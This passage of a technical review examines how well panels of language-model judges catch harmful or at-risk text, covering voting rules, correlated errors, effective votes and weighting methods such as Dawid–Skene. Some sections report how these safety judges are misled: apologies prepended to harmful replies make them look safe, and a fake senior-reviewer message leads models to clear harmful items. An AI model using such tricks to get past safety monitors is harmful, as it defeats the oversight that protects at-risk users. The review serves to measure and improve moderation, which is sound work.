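On 12,178 test posts, the word-based classifier was right 91.9% of the time and the fine-tuned language model 88.6%. The researchers tried two versions of the sum, which did almost equally well. Their preferred version was right 93.8% of the time, a clear gain over the word-based classifier alone. The gain came mostly from posts about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, the only category where the language model was clearly stronger. Combining the two did little for suicidal ideation, where the word-based classifier was already far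 ahead. The sum missed 37 of the 2,000 posts with that label, compared with 40 for the word-based classifier alone, a difference that could easily be chance (P = 0.68).

Kallstenius and colleagues also report that the combination cut missed suicidal-ideation posts 17.6-fold compared with the original GPT-4o-mini, which missed 650 and was not in the ensemble. Their revision history shows how easily a weak baseline can make a combination look better than it is. The submitted version reported 74.5% accuracy for the fine-tuned model because the researchers had tested it with a different answer format from the one used in training. Correcting the format raised its accuracy by about 14 points.

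A specialised classifier can be the "one good model" that a panel has to beat. In *From LLM-anation to LLM-orchestrator* (2025), a vote among four commercial language models averaged 74.5% accuracy on three toxicity datasets. A pipeline built around small specialised models did better than every voting scheme in the comparison and made far fewer calls to large models.

Evidence on hate speech points the same way, though less directly. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (Dang, Mitrović and Granitzer, 2026) used votes from four open models to label 240,647 web texts, trained models on those labels, and tested them on datasets labelled by people. For Qwen2.5-14B, the largest of the four voters, training on the vote's labels raised F1 in English from 69.4% to 74.2%, but lowered it in German from 71.7% to 69.9% and in Vietnamese from 71.9% to 70.9%.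 Training on human labels raised its F1 in all three languages. The drops may have occurred because the smaller models' votes made the labels less accurate than the largest model's own, or because over 97% of the training texts were labelled "neutral".

### Mixed panels against copies of one model

If a vote is useful because the models make different errors, a mixed panel should beat several copies of one model. *HeteroGuard* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six small models of 4 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different family. It compared all 20 possible panels of three with three copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of the six. The copies ran with some randomness, so their answers could differ. Every panel judged the replies of five other models to 5,000 prompts, and a reply was marked as harmful if at least two of the three panel members voted that way.

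The rates for the mixed panels below are medians over the 20 combinations:

| Model whose replies the panels judged | Mixed: sensitivity | Mixed: false alarms | Copies: sensitivity | Copies: false alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GLM-4-9B-Chat | 43.6% | 3.5% | 49.6% | 5.4% |
| GLM-4-32B | 41.4% | 4.7% | 51.4% | 6.4% |
| phi-4 | 21.6% | 2.9% | 30.6% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 49.5% | 10.8% | 37.9% | 4.8% |
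| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.2% | 12.9% | 36.6% | 4.8% |

In every row, the panel that caught more harmful replies also raised more false alarms. Chen and colleagues emphasise the two GLM models, where mixed panels had better precision and fewer false alarms, and argue that this did not come merely from flagging fewer replies. But sensitivity fell by six and ten points in those rows. The typical mixed panel had a higher F1 than the copies on two of the five models and a lower F1 on three. Mixing the judges changed how readily the panel flagged a reply but did not reliably make the panel more accurate.

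Which models were on a panel mattered more than whether the panel was mixed. For GLM-4-32B, the middle half of the mixed panels had precisions from 22.6% to 46.5%, while the median mixed panel's precision differed from that of the three copies by only five percentage points. Some combinations were clearly good, but a team would need trustworthy labels to find them.

A panel of different models can flag text that several copies of one model miss. In one example, phi-4 was asked for a story in which a girl fights a sexist boy who cries and begs as other girls laugh, and it wrote a scene of gendered taunting and humiliation. All three copies of Llama labelled the reply safe. In a mixed panel, Qwen3-8B and Gemma flagged it and outvoted Llama, which matched the reference label.

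Chen and colleagues took that reference label from another model, Qwen3-235B, a much larger relative of the Qwen3-8B judge, and treated it as the truth for all their results. A second frontier model agreed with Qwen3-235B on 99 of 100 sampled replies, but the two together marked only nine of those as harmful, so the check gives little evidence about difficult harmful cases. A panel could score well by making the same mistakes as Qwen3-235B. The results show how closely panels match that model's judgements, which may differ from how closely they match people's.

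### When nobody knows which member is best

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) offers a better argument for panels, although it mainly compares them with the average judge. Vaugrante and Hagendorff combined ten models with three prompts and four rating scales to make 120 judges, each of which rated the toxicity of 521 artificial sentences. The reference score for each sentence was the average of 15 people's ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

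For each group of three judges, the researchers combined the judges' biases instead of having them vote for a label. Bias here means the average amount by which a judge rates sentences too high or too low. Groups with three different models had 34.6% less bias than the average single judge. When the three also had to share the same prompt and scale, the reduction was 18.6%, which is a better estimate of the effect of using different models.

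Averaging could not have increased the bias on this measure. If one judge rates 0.2 points too high and another 0.1 too low, their average is 0.05 too high, which is less than the 0.15 by which they are off on average. If both err in the same direction, averaging does not reduce the bias. The reduction therefore measures how often the judges err in opposite directions. It does not show that a group beats its best member, and some single judges had almost no bias. The reduction is also small, from about 0.16 to 0.10 points on the seven-point scale, and it concerns the overall bias of the ratings rather than the error on any one sentence.

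The best judge is hard to identify beforehand. Across the 12 combinations of prompt and scale, six different models ranked first on toxicity. GLM-5.3 ranked first in four combinations and ninth in two others. A team that picks the best model from someone else's earlier test may get an ordinary one under its own instructions. In that case, the average member fairly represents the model the team would have used instead of a vote.

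A team with human labels for its own material can check whether voting helps by finding the best single model and counting how often the other models' votes correct its errors and how often they overturn its correct answers. Dropping an obviously weak model, as Holley and colleagues could have done, may improve the result more than adding another model. Voting helps most when the remaining models are about equally good but make errors on different texts, as GPT-5, Claude and Gemini partly did on the crisis posts.

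## How much do shared mistakes weaken the vote?

If three models each miss 20% of at-risk posts, they may all miss the same ones, and then their majority vote is no better than a single model. It's also possible that no two models miss the same post, so two correct models always outvote the third. Real panels fall between these extremes, and error correlation measures how much their mistakes overlap.

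To calculate it for two models, write 1 for every item a model labels wrongly and 0 for every item it labels correctly, then take the ordinary correlation between the two columns. Independent errors give a correlation of 0, and errors on exactly the same items give 1. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the correlation to work out how often both models are wrong:

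joint error rate = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If two models each miss 20% of at-risk posts, they will both miss the same 4% of those posts if their errors are independent, and the same 10.2% if the correlation is 0.39.

### The effective number of votes

For a whole panel, Kohli uses a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys. People from the same neighbourhood tend to give similar answers, so interviewing ten of them provides less information than interviewing ten people from across the country. Applied to a panel, the formula gives the effective number of votes, which is the number of independent votes that would carry as much information as the panel's correlated ones.

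Suppose that k models have the same error rate and that every pair has error correlation ρ. Let v be the variance of one model's errors. The average of the k models' errors then has this variance:

[k × v + k(k − 1) × ρv] ÷ k² = v × [1 + (k − 1)ρ] ÷ k

The first term in the brackets adds up the models' own variances, and the other adds up the covariances between them. With n independent models, the variance would be v ÷ n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

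effective number of votes = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Kohli's nine models had a mean correlation of 0.391, so their effective number of votes is 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 ÷ 4.128 = 2.18. As k grows, this number approaches 1 ÷ ρ, which here is about 2.6. Adding more models would therefore never give three effective votes unless the new models lowered the mean correlation. At the same correlation, three models already provide 1.68 effective votes and five provide 1.95.

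The effective number of votes measures how much the share of wrong votes varies from item to item. It does not measure accuracy, so a panel of poor models can have the same value as a panel of good ones.

Suppose that in the earlier example of three models and 10,000 posts, the models' errors have a correlation of 0.39 both among the at-risk posts and among the harmless ones. The correlation between pairs of models does not determine how often all three err together, so the calculation needs a further assumption. The beta-binomial model assumes that some posts are easier to misread than others and that the models err independently on posts of equal difficulty. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, used it to predict the accuracy of votes among repeated runs of one model. The median error of these predictions was under one percentage point, while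 predictions that assumed independence were off by eight or nine.

| Rule | Misses, independent errors | Misses, correlation 0.39 | False alarms, independent errors | False alarms, correlation 0.39 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Any-flag (1 of 3) | 4 | 33 | 2,575 | 1,824 |
| Majority (2 of 3) | 52 | 87 | 266 | 767 |
| Unanimity (3 of 3) | 244 | 180 | 10 | 259 |

A single model misses 100 at-risk posts and raises 950 false alarms, and correlated errors bring every rule's results closer to those figures. The majority rule still makes fewer errors of both kinds than one model, but it loses most of its advantage. Any-flag misses eight times as many at-risk posts as it would with independent errors, which matters most to a team that chose the rule so that it would miss almost nobody.

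### Nine models and 100 human labels per item

Kohli's nine models came from seven families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They labelled 1,000 items from each of three datasets. For MNLI and SNLI, the models decided whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For AlphaNLI, they chose which of two hypotheses was the better explanation. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli used their most common answer as the gold label.

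To see how the same models would perform if their errors were independent, Kohli simulated a panel. The simulation sorted items into three difficulty levels by how much the human labellers disagreed. At each level, it used the rates at which each model had actually given each answer for each gold label. For each item, it drew the nine votes separately from those rates and took the majority, repeating this 10,000 times. The simulated models were therefore as accurate as the real ones, but they tended to fail on the same items only as much as the difficulty level explained.

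| Dataset | Effective votes | Real panel | Simulated independent panel | Best single model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 94.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 91.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 96.3% | 91.2% |

The real panel fell 8 to 22 percentage points short of the simulated one. On MNLI, six of the nine models each lowered the panel's accuracy, and removing Gemini alone raised it by 1.3 points. Rewording the prompt or adding randomness to the answers hardly changed the effective number of votes. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered that number to 1.94, perhaps because their reasoning led them to the same mistakes.

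All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items (5.1%). Kohli would have expected fewer than one such item if the models' errors were independent. In about half of these cases, the models wrongly labelled the item a contradiction, although contradictions made up only 16.5% of the gold labels. If all the models in a panel lean towards the same label, voting will not remove that bias.

The models were unanimous on 319 items and right on 290 of those, or 90.9%. If equally accurate models had made their errors independently, more than 99.9% of their unanimous labels would have been right. Unanimous labels were still more reliable than the others, since the panel was right on only 63.1% of the items on which the models disagreed.

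Some of these errors may be defensible readings. Of the 51 items that every model got wrong, 36 came from the third of the dataset on which people disagreed most, and on 22 fewer than half the human labellers chose the gold label. But ambiguity does not explain all the shared errors, because the nine models still provided only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

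### From textual inference to sensitive text

Kohli's items were sentences about everyday matters, not posts about suicide or requests for weapons. The formula applies to any labelling task, but a team has to measure the correlation on the material it labels. Models might share more mistakes on sensitive text because their developers have trained them to be cautious about the same subjects. They might share fewer if detailed instructions settle the ambiguous cases.

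The 90.9% figure is especially hard to apply elsewhere, because how often a unanimous verdict is right depends on prevalence. In the example with correlated errors, a unanimous "safe" is right 99.6% of the time because most posts are harmless. Yet the models unanimously label posts from 33 of the 500 people at risk as "safe".

The available evidence on safety data gives no reason to expect models to make errors independently. In Hu and Qu's experiment, six open models had a mean error correlation of 0.33 on harmless items alone. By Kish's formula, their six votes were equivalent to 2.3 independent votes. The models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, so larger ones might behave differently.

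*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 models on the same three inference tasks that Kohli used. The models provided between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes, no more than Kohli's nine models did. Li and colleagues also had 32 models label 1,000 online comments for toxicity. For this panel they used another measure, which compares the variety in the models' departures from human opinion with the variety among independently drawn human labels. By this measure, the panel was as varied as 2.84 human labels on toxicity, compared with 4.2 to 6.5 on the inference tasks. The comparison is loose because the toxicity panel had different members, but it does not suggest that models are more varied when they judge toxic text.

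A vote can still work very well when the models' errors fall on different items. In *Schadenfreude in the Digital Public Sphere* (2026), a study of Facebook news engagement, the majority vote of three models matched the human label on 96.0% of 200 items, while the single models matched it on 84.0% to 87.5%. Three models with independent errors and accuracies in that range should reach between 93% and 96%, so this panel lost little or nothing to shared mistakes. With only 200 items, the panel's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 92% to 98%.

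Researchers should calculate the correlation between models' errors separately for harmful and harmless items, because models can differ greatly in how readily they flag text. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for content moderators, found that Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 85% of harmless content and missed 8% of harmful content, while OLMo-2-7B wrongly flagged 10% and missed 54%. If half the items were harmful and these two models erred independently within each half, their errors across all items would have a correlation of about −0.36, because one errs mostly on harmless items and the other mostly on harmful ones. The pair would then look better than independent, even though their errors are independent within each type of item.

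### Different developers, similar mistakes

Teams often choose models from several companies, hoping they will make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this assumption on two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. In one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would have given 33%. In the other, with 349 models and usually ten options, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice.

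These percentages matter most for schemes with many categories, where a correct label can win with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are spread across several labels. When the only labels are "safe" and "unsafe", two models that are both wrong always agree, so the important measure is how often they are wrong together. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that wrong votes were concentrated, with models that failed a question picking the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although for 98.4% of questions at least one model was right.

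Kim and colleagues found that models shared somewhat more errors when they came from the same company or were built on the same architecture. In the collection of 71 models, agreement on wrong answers was about 2 percentage points higher when two models had the same developer, and 5 points higher with a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy. The link with accuracy may be partly because strong models fail mainly on questions with a tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. Whatever the cause, a team that picks the best model from each company may be choosing models whose remaining errors are unusually similar.

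Company names can also be a poor guide to which models behave alike. When Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong, they gave the same answer 99.9% of the time, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs all combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Pairs from the same company averaged 0.44, only slightly more than the 0.39 for other pairs. Keeping only the most accurate model from each family reduced the panel to 1.93 effective votes.

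Repeated runs of one model share mistakes far more than different models from one company do. Yang and colleagues built juries by running a single judge several times with some randomness. On a difficult test in which the judge picks the better of two answers, the error correlation between runs was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Five runs therefore gave little more than one effective vote for Qwen3 and about 1.3 for MiniMax. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time in a single run and 48.2% in a vote of five. Juries that mixed different models also did worse than they would have if the models' errors had been independent.

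Adding a different type of system to the vote may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a decision model called Jev. For 82 of the 83 items that Jev got wrong with high confidence, the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer. Such a large overlap may also mean that some of the reference labels were wrong.

Even when mixing model families lowers the correlation between errors, it may barely reduce the number of shared mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 open-weight models, using simple classifiers called probes to read each model's verdicts on true and false claims from its internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another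 type of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

This follows from their formula. If two models each miss 20% of at-risk posts and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both will miss 9.8% of the posts. Replacing one with an equally accurate model lowers this to 8.2% if the correlation falls to 0.26. But if the replacement misses 25% of the posts at that same correlation, the joint rate is 9.5%, and most of the benefit is lost.

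### Choosing models that fail differently

If company names are unreliable, a team could try to measure how different the models are. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, did this without using correct answers. They collected replies from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed the replies with a standard type of file compressor. If two models' replies take much less space when compressed together than separately, the replies share patterns. Tieman and Markou then removed the part of the similarity that reply length and the mix of characters could explain, which left similarity in how the replies were put together.

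Pairs that differed more on this measure shared fewer wrong answers on ten question-answering benchmarks, though the relationship was modest. The researchers then compared the 200 most diverse panels of five with other panels whose members were about as accurate. Under majority voting, the diverse panels gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for the others. They also gave slightly more correct answers, 72.4 compared with 71.6. On the remaining questions, no three models agreed.

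Li and colleagues used labelled items to improve panels of the five or seven most accurate judges. They replaced at most two members, ranked between first and sixth in accuracy, with models ranked between 15th and 32nd. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points across four datasets, including the toxicity comments. Removing a strong model can therefore help if the remaining members already make most of the same judgements, but the gain is small and finding the right replacement requires labelled items.

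Cutting wrong answers by a tenth is worthwhile if it only requires choosing different models. But most of the problem remains, since Kohli's panels fell 8 to 22 points short of independent voting. Tieman and Markou suggest that current models offer little diversity, possibly because their developers use similar data and methods. None of these studies tested whether choosing models this way reduces missed posts about suicide or abuse.

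### Apologies that make a reply look safe

Some shared mistakes come from surface features of the text. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 models from five families which of two AI replies was safer. The replies answered prompts about self-harm, child sexual abuse, toxicity, sexual content and misinformation. In one test, they paired each reply with a copy that began with an apology and a refusal but then gave the same content, so the correct verdict was a tie.

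Nine of the 11 models preferred the apologetic copy. GPT-4 Turbo had the strongest preference, choosing the apologetic copy 97 percentage points more often than the original. Command R preferred the original by 49 points, and Command R Plus was almost neutral. A more realistic test compared replies from two different models and added the apology to all the replies from one of them. This changed that model's win rate by up to 15 points. Swapping the order of the two replies had a larger effect, of up to 29 points.

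Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant then tried three majority-vote juries. One combined the larger model from each family, and another combined the smaller ones. For the third, they chose Command R Plus for its resistance to such features, and Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Sonnet for their agreement with people. Llama and Claude also had opposite order biases of similar size, with Llama favouring the first reply and Claude the second.

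This third jury was the least affected by surface features, but apologies and order still influenced it. The members' individual results suggest that apologies did so because Llama and Claude, which held two of the three votes, both favoured apologetic replies. Choosing members with opposite biases about order can cancel those biases in the vote, but it doesn't correct a bias the members share.

The jury matched the human verdict on 70% of pairs, compared with 71% for its best member, Llama. Both scored 59% on self-harm, which had only 108 pairs. Agreement with people can also hide the problem, because a judge that responds only to apologies will score well if most of the safe replies in a test set contain them. The jury's models were from 2024 and compared replies instead of labelling them one at a time, so the effect may be larger or smaller in a current panel. A team can run the same check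 by adding an apology to replies it knows to be harmful and counting how many labels change.

### A misleading message to the whole panel

Hu and Qu tested what happens when every member of a six-model panel reads the same misleading message. Each model first judged each item alone, then judged it again after reading a message that appeared to report the opinions of six other reviewers. The researchers had written these opinions, and no model saw another panel member's real answer.

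When the supposed reviewers all gave the wrong label, the panel flagged every harmless item in all six datasets. When they abstained, it flagged 43.0% of harmless items, compared with 21.6% when the models judged alone, so even a message with no opinion in it led the panel to flag more harmless items.

On average, when a message contradicted a model's verdict, the model switched to "unsafe" 75% of the time but to "safe" only 17% of the time. As a result, the panel's miss rate rose only slightly, from 6.3% with abstaining reviewers to 7.7% with misleading ones. The models differed widely, however. Qwen2.5-7B followed more than 95% of messages in either direction, while the larger Qwen2.5-32B usually kept its verdict.

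Models can still miss harmful text if the message appears to come from someone in authority. When a supposed senior reviewer called a harmful item safe, Qwen2.5-7B gave up 99% of its correct verdicts and Llama-3.1-8B gave up 76%, while Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B gave up none. A panel of the more susceptible models could clear text that each of them would have flagged without the message.

After the misleading message, the average model wrongly flagged 87.5% of harmless items. A majority of six such models would flag nearly all of them even if their errors were independent, so measuring error correlation would not have revealed the problem.

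Context can also reverse the leaning for which a team chose a model. OLMo-2-7B leaned strongly towards "safe" in *Safety-Flag*, so a team might add it to balance models that flag too much. But after Hu and Qu's message with abstaining reviewers, it flagged every item in the three datasets for which they report this comparison. Telling a model to think for itself helped only partly, restoring 44% of the verdicts that the messages had changed in Qwen2.5-7B.

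### What separate prompting secures

Prompting each model separately stops one model's mistake from spreading to the others. It also keeps disagreement visible, because a model's label can't shift to match the others' labels.

Voting gives no protection against misleading material that every model receives. The models in Hu and Qu's experiment did not see one another's answers, but the panel still failed because they had all read the same message. In a real system, the shared material could be a summary of the conversation, a user's report or a note from an earlier reviewer. Teams can leave earlier verdicts out of the prompt, but some misleading material is part of the text being labelled, such as an apology before a harmful answer. The models also share instructions, and the definition of child abuse given to the crisis panel led it to apply that label too often.

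Separate prompting also cannot remove habits that the models acquired in training. To find out how much these habits matter, a team needs gold labels for its own material and a count of the at-risk posts that every model misses. Kohli's estimate of the effective number of votes settled after 200 to 300 items. If a similar number of at-risk posts is enough to measure shared misses, a team whose material contains 5% at-risk posts would have to label 4,000 to 6,000 randomly chosen posts to find that many.

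## Can weighting the models do better than counting their votes?

A majority vote counts every flag equally, even when some models' flags are stronger evidence of harm than others. In the *Safety-Flag* tests, Llama-3.1-8B flagged harmless content almost as often as harmful content, so its flags are hardly evidence of harm. OLMo-2-7B was 4.6 times as likely to flag a harmful text as a harmless one. A weighted vote takes such differences into account.

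### Adding up the evidence

Suppose that model j flags a share sⱼ of at-risk posts and a share fⱼ of harmless ones, and that the prevalence of risk is π. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a post is at risk, given the votes, equal the prior odds π ÷ (1 − π) multiplied by a ratio: the probability of those votes on an at-risk post, divided by their probability on a harmless one. If the models err independently within each kind of post, the ratio splits into one factor per model. The factor is sⱼ ÷ fⱼ for a model that flags the post and (1 − sⱼ) ÷ (1 − fⱼ) for a model that does not. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

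score = log(π ÷ (1 − π)) + Σ log(sⱼ ÷ fⱼ) over the models that flag + Σ log((1 − sⱼ) ÷ (1 − fⱼ)) over the models that do not

Posts with a score above zero are more likely at risk than not, and flagging exactly those posts gives the fewest expected errors. If one miss is as bad as c false alarms, the cut-off drops from zero to −log c.

*Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) credits the basic result to Nitzan and Paroush (1982), who gave each voter the weight log(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the voter's probability of being right. The version above, with separate error rates for the two kinds of post, appears in Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*.

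When all models have the same two rates, the score depends only on the number of flags, and weighting reduces to the m-of-k rules. With three models that flag 80% of at-risk posts and 10% of harmless ones, at a prevalence of 5%, two flags give a score of 2 × 2.08 − 1.50 − 2.94 = −0.29 (using natural logarithms), or a probability of 43%, as in the earlier table. The prior has to change with the setting. At OpenAI's prevalence estimate of 0.05%, it contributes −7.6 instead of −2.94.

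### One reliable model against two weak ones

Suppose that model A flags 90% of at-risk posts and 1% of harmless ones, while B and C each flag 60% and 30%. At a prevalence of 5%, a post that only A flags has this score:

log(0.90 ÷ 0.01) + 2 × log(0.40 ÷ 0.70) + log(0.05 ÷ 0.95) = 4.50 − 1.12 − 2.94 = 0.44

The post has a 61% probability of being at risk, even though only model A flagged it and the other two did not. Among 10,000 posts, 72 at-risk posts and about 47 harmless ones would receive this pattern of votes. The opposite pattern, with flags from B and C but not from A, would occur on 18 at-risk posts and 846 harmless ones. A team would want to flag those posts only if it considered a miss at least 47 times as bad as a false alarm.

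With the cut-off at zero, the weighted vote follows A on every post, so B and C are not worth running in this case. The weighted vote has 50 misses and 95 false alarms, compared with 104 and 895 for a plain majority.

In the simplest case, the two kinds of post are equally common and each model errs equally often on both. The best of three models then outweighs the other two if its odds of being right exceed the product of theirs. This is the same condition used earlier to determine whether a majority beats its best member. Weighting three models in this case therefore means choosing between the plain majority and the best model, though larger panels allow more combinations.

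*Evaluating LLMs that grade other LLMs*, a tutorial for NTQR, a software package that evaluates classifiers without gold labels, describes a test in which Gemini Pro, a Mistral model and GPT-4 Turbo checked 281 arithmetic solutions. Of these, 237 were wrong. GPT-4 Turbo was the only model to reject 189 of the solutions, so the majority vote passed them, although 169 were wrong. Across all 281 solutions, the majority vote was right on 83, compared with 232 for GPT-4 Turbo alone.

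With the models' true error rates, the formula gives a 90% probability that a solution is wrong when only GPT-4 Turbo objects, close to the observed 89%. But most of that probability comes from the prior, because wrong solutions were so common that rejecting every solution would have been right 237 times, slightly more often than GPT-4 Turbo was.

These calculations use known error rates, but in practice a team has to estimate them from gold labels, and small samples give unstable weights. If a model catches 18 of 20 at-risk posts, its true sensitivity could be from about 70% to 97%. If it raises no false alarms in the sample, its estimated false-alarm rate is zero and its flag gets infinite weight. Adding a small number to each count keeps the weight finite.

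### Dawid–Skene, one round by hand

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the error rates without gold labels. Their application was patient records, where several observers may record the same fact differently and nobody knows the true answer. The method alternates between guessing the labels from the error rates and guessing the error rates from the labels:

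1. Give each post its majority label.
2. Treat those labels as true and estimate the prevalence and each model's confusion matrix, a table of how often the model gives each answer for each true label. With two labels, the matrix contains just the sensitivity, the false-alarm rate and their complements.
3. Use these estimates in the weighted rule to calculate the probability of each label for each post.
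4. Re-estimate the prevalence and the matrices, counting each post partly as at risk and partly as harmless according to its probability. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose that three models label 20 posts:

| A | B | C | Posts | Majority label | Probability of risk after one round |
|---|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| flag | flag | flag | 3 | at risk | 98% |
| flag | flag | – | 3 | at risk | 90% |
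| flag | – | flag | 3 | at risk | 90% |
| – | flag | flag | 1 | at risk | 38% |
| flag | – | – | 1 | harmless | 62% |
| – | flag | – | 3 | harmless | 10% |
| – | – | flag | 3 | harmless | 10% |
| – | – | – | 3 | harmless | 2% |

The majority labels ten posts at risk and ten harmless, so the estimated prevalence is 50%. A flagged nine of the ten "at-risk" posts and one of the ten "harmless" ones, which gives it rates of 0.9 and 0.1. B and C each flagged seven and three, for rates of 0.7 and 0.3. For the post that only A flagged, the two possibilities compare as follows:

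at risk: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0405

harmless: 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0245

The probability of risk is 0.0405 ÷ 0.0650 = 62%, so the label changes from harmless to at risk. The label of the post that only B and C flagged changes from at risk to harmless.

In the second round, the probability for the post that only A flagged rises to 75%. With further rounds, A's estimated accuracy gradually rises to 100%, and the final labels are the same as A's votes. Twenty posts with no gold labels cannot justify that much confidence in A, but nothing in the procedure prevents it.

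The method can work well with language models. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) tested a simplified version that gives each model a single reliability figure. They chose nine small models that varied in size, speciality and family, and tested them on 1,560 general-knowledge, reasoning and mathematics questions. The weighted panel answered 76.9% of the questions correctly, 2.0 percentage points more than its best member. Weights fitted to gold labels were not significantly better than weights estimated without them.

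### When agreement misleads

Dawid–Skene gives a high weight to models that agree with its current estimates of the labels. If several models share the same mistakes, their votes help to determine those estimates. Their agreement with the estimates then makes them look reliable, which increases their weight in the next round.

In *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, Berti-Equille (2026) built a panel with this problem from 13 question-answering systems based on five underlying models. Six systems used Llama 3.2 and were right on only 43% to 49% of questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while four used Qwen2.5 and were right on 76% to 83%. Dawid–Skene-type methods ranked the Llama group as the most reliable and did worse than a plain majority vote. The same software worked properly on simulated systems with independent errors.

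The weighted rule also overcounts correlated votes, even when the error rates are correct. Suppose one model flags 80% of at-risk posts and 10% of harmless ones, and a second model is an exact copy of it. Two flags are then no more evidence than one. If both flag a post and the prevalence is 5%, the true probability of risk is 30%, but the formula counts the evidence twice and gives 77%. Balasubramanian and colleagues constructed a more extreme case with three models, in which the formula gives 97% and the correct probability is 4%.

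NTQR's example suggests that even weak correlation can distort the estimates. The correlation between any two of its three models' errors was at most 0.16 in either direction, on both correct and incorrect solutions. But estimating the error rates as if the models erred independently gave the Mistral model an accuracy of 103.6% on correct solutions. An impossible value like this is a sign that the independence assumption has failed, but there would be no such sign if the estimate were wrong but still possible.

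Three models choosing between two labels provide just enough information to estimate the unknowns, with none left over for a check. Their votes form eight patterns, whose shares provide seven independent numbers, and there are seven unknowns: two rates for each model and the prevalence. Two models provide three numbers for five unknowns, so they need outside information. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied Dawid–Skene to two models and used 400 human labels to set the starting estimates.

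Rare labels cause a separate problem. The crisis posts have 15 labels, so each model's confusion matrix has 210 free values, 14 for each true label. For past passive suicidal thoughts, the method would have to estimate 14 values per model from four test posts, without knowing which four they are.

A single reliability figure per model avoids this but can hide missed at-risk posts. For the cautious models described earlier, which flag 40% of at-risk posts and 2% of harmless ones, that figure would be 95%. A rule that uses only this figure would treat such a model's "safe" vote as 19 to 1 evidence that the post is harmless. The correct ratio is 0.98 to 0.60, or about 1.6 to 1.

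### Modelling the dependence

Berti-Equille counts a group of models that share a base model, or that agree unusually often, as about one vote. On 10,000 MMLU questions, this raised accuracy to 70.7%, from 67.4% for a plain majority. But across 2,852 smaller panels, the discount helped when the largest group was weaker than the other members and hurt when it was the strongest. Berti-Equille found no statistic that could distinguish the two cases without gold labels.

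Balasubramanian and colleagues instead estimate how each pair of models votes together. They use an Ising model, originally developed to describe magnets, with one value for each model's tendency to flag and another for each pair's tendency to flag together. In the simpler version, the pair values are the same for at-risk and harmless items, and the result is still a weighted vote, with weights that account for redundancy between models. In the fuller version, the pair values depend on the true label, so the score gains an extra term for each pair of models that both flag an item. They fit the model without gold labels, alternating between estimating the labels and estimating the parameters, as in Dawid–Skene.

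They tested the method on online comments that people had rated for toxicity. With six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, the fuller version was right on 79% of comments, compared with 72% for a weighted vote that assumed independence and 69% for a plain majority. Amazon Science's *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* reports results for ten models: 79.2% for the fuller version, 69.4% for the weighted vote and 69.5% for the plain majority. The four extra models hardly changed the fuller version's accuracy. The article's headline gains of 9% to 14% over weighted voting on three tasks are relative gains, equal to about 7 to 10 percentage points.

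The researchers sampled evenly across the range of toxicity ratings, so about half of the test comments were toxic. They fitted the method to as many as 3,000 unlabelled comments. If 5% of posts were at-risk, 3,000 posts would include only 150 such posts, and the ten-model version would have to estimate 55 values from them. The gains may therefore be much smaller where risk is rare.

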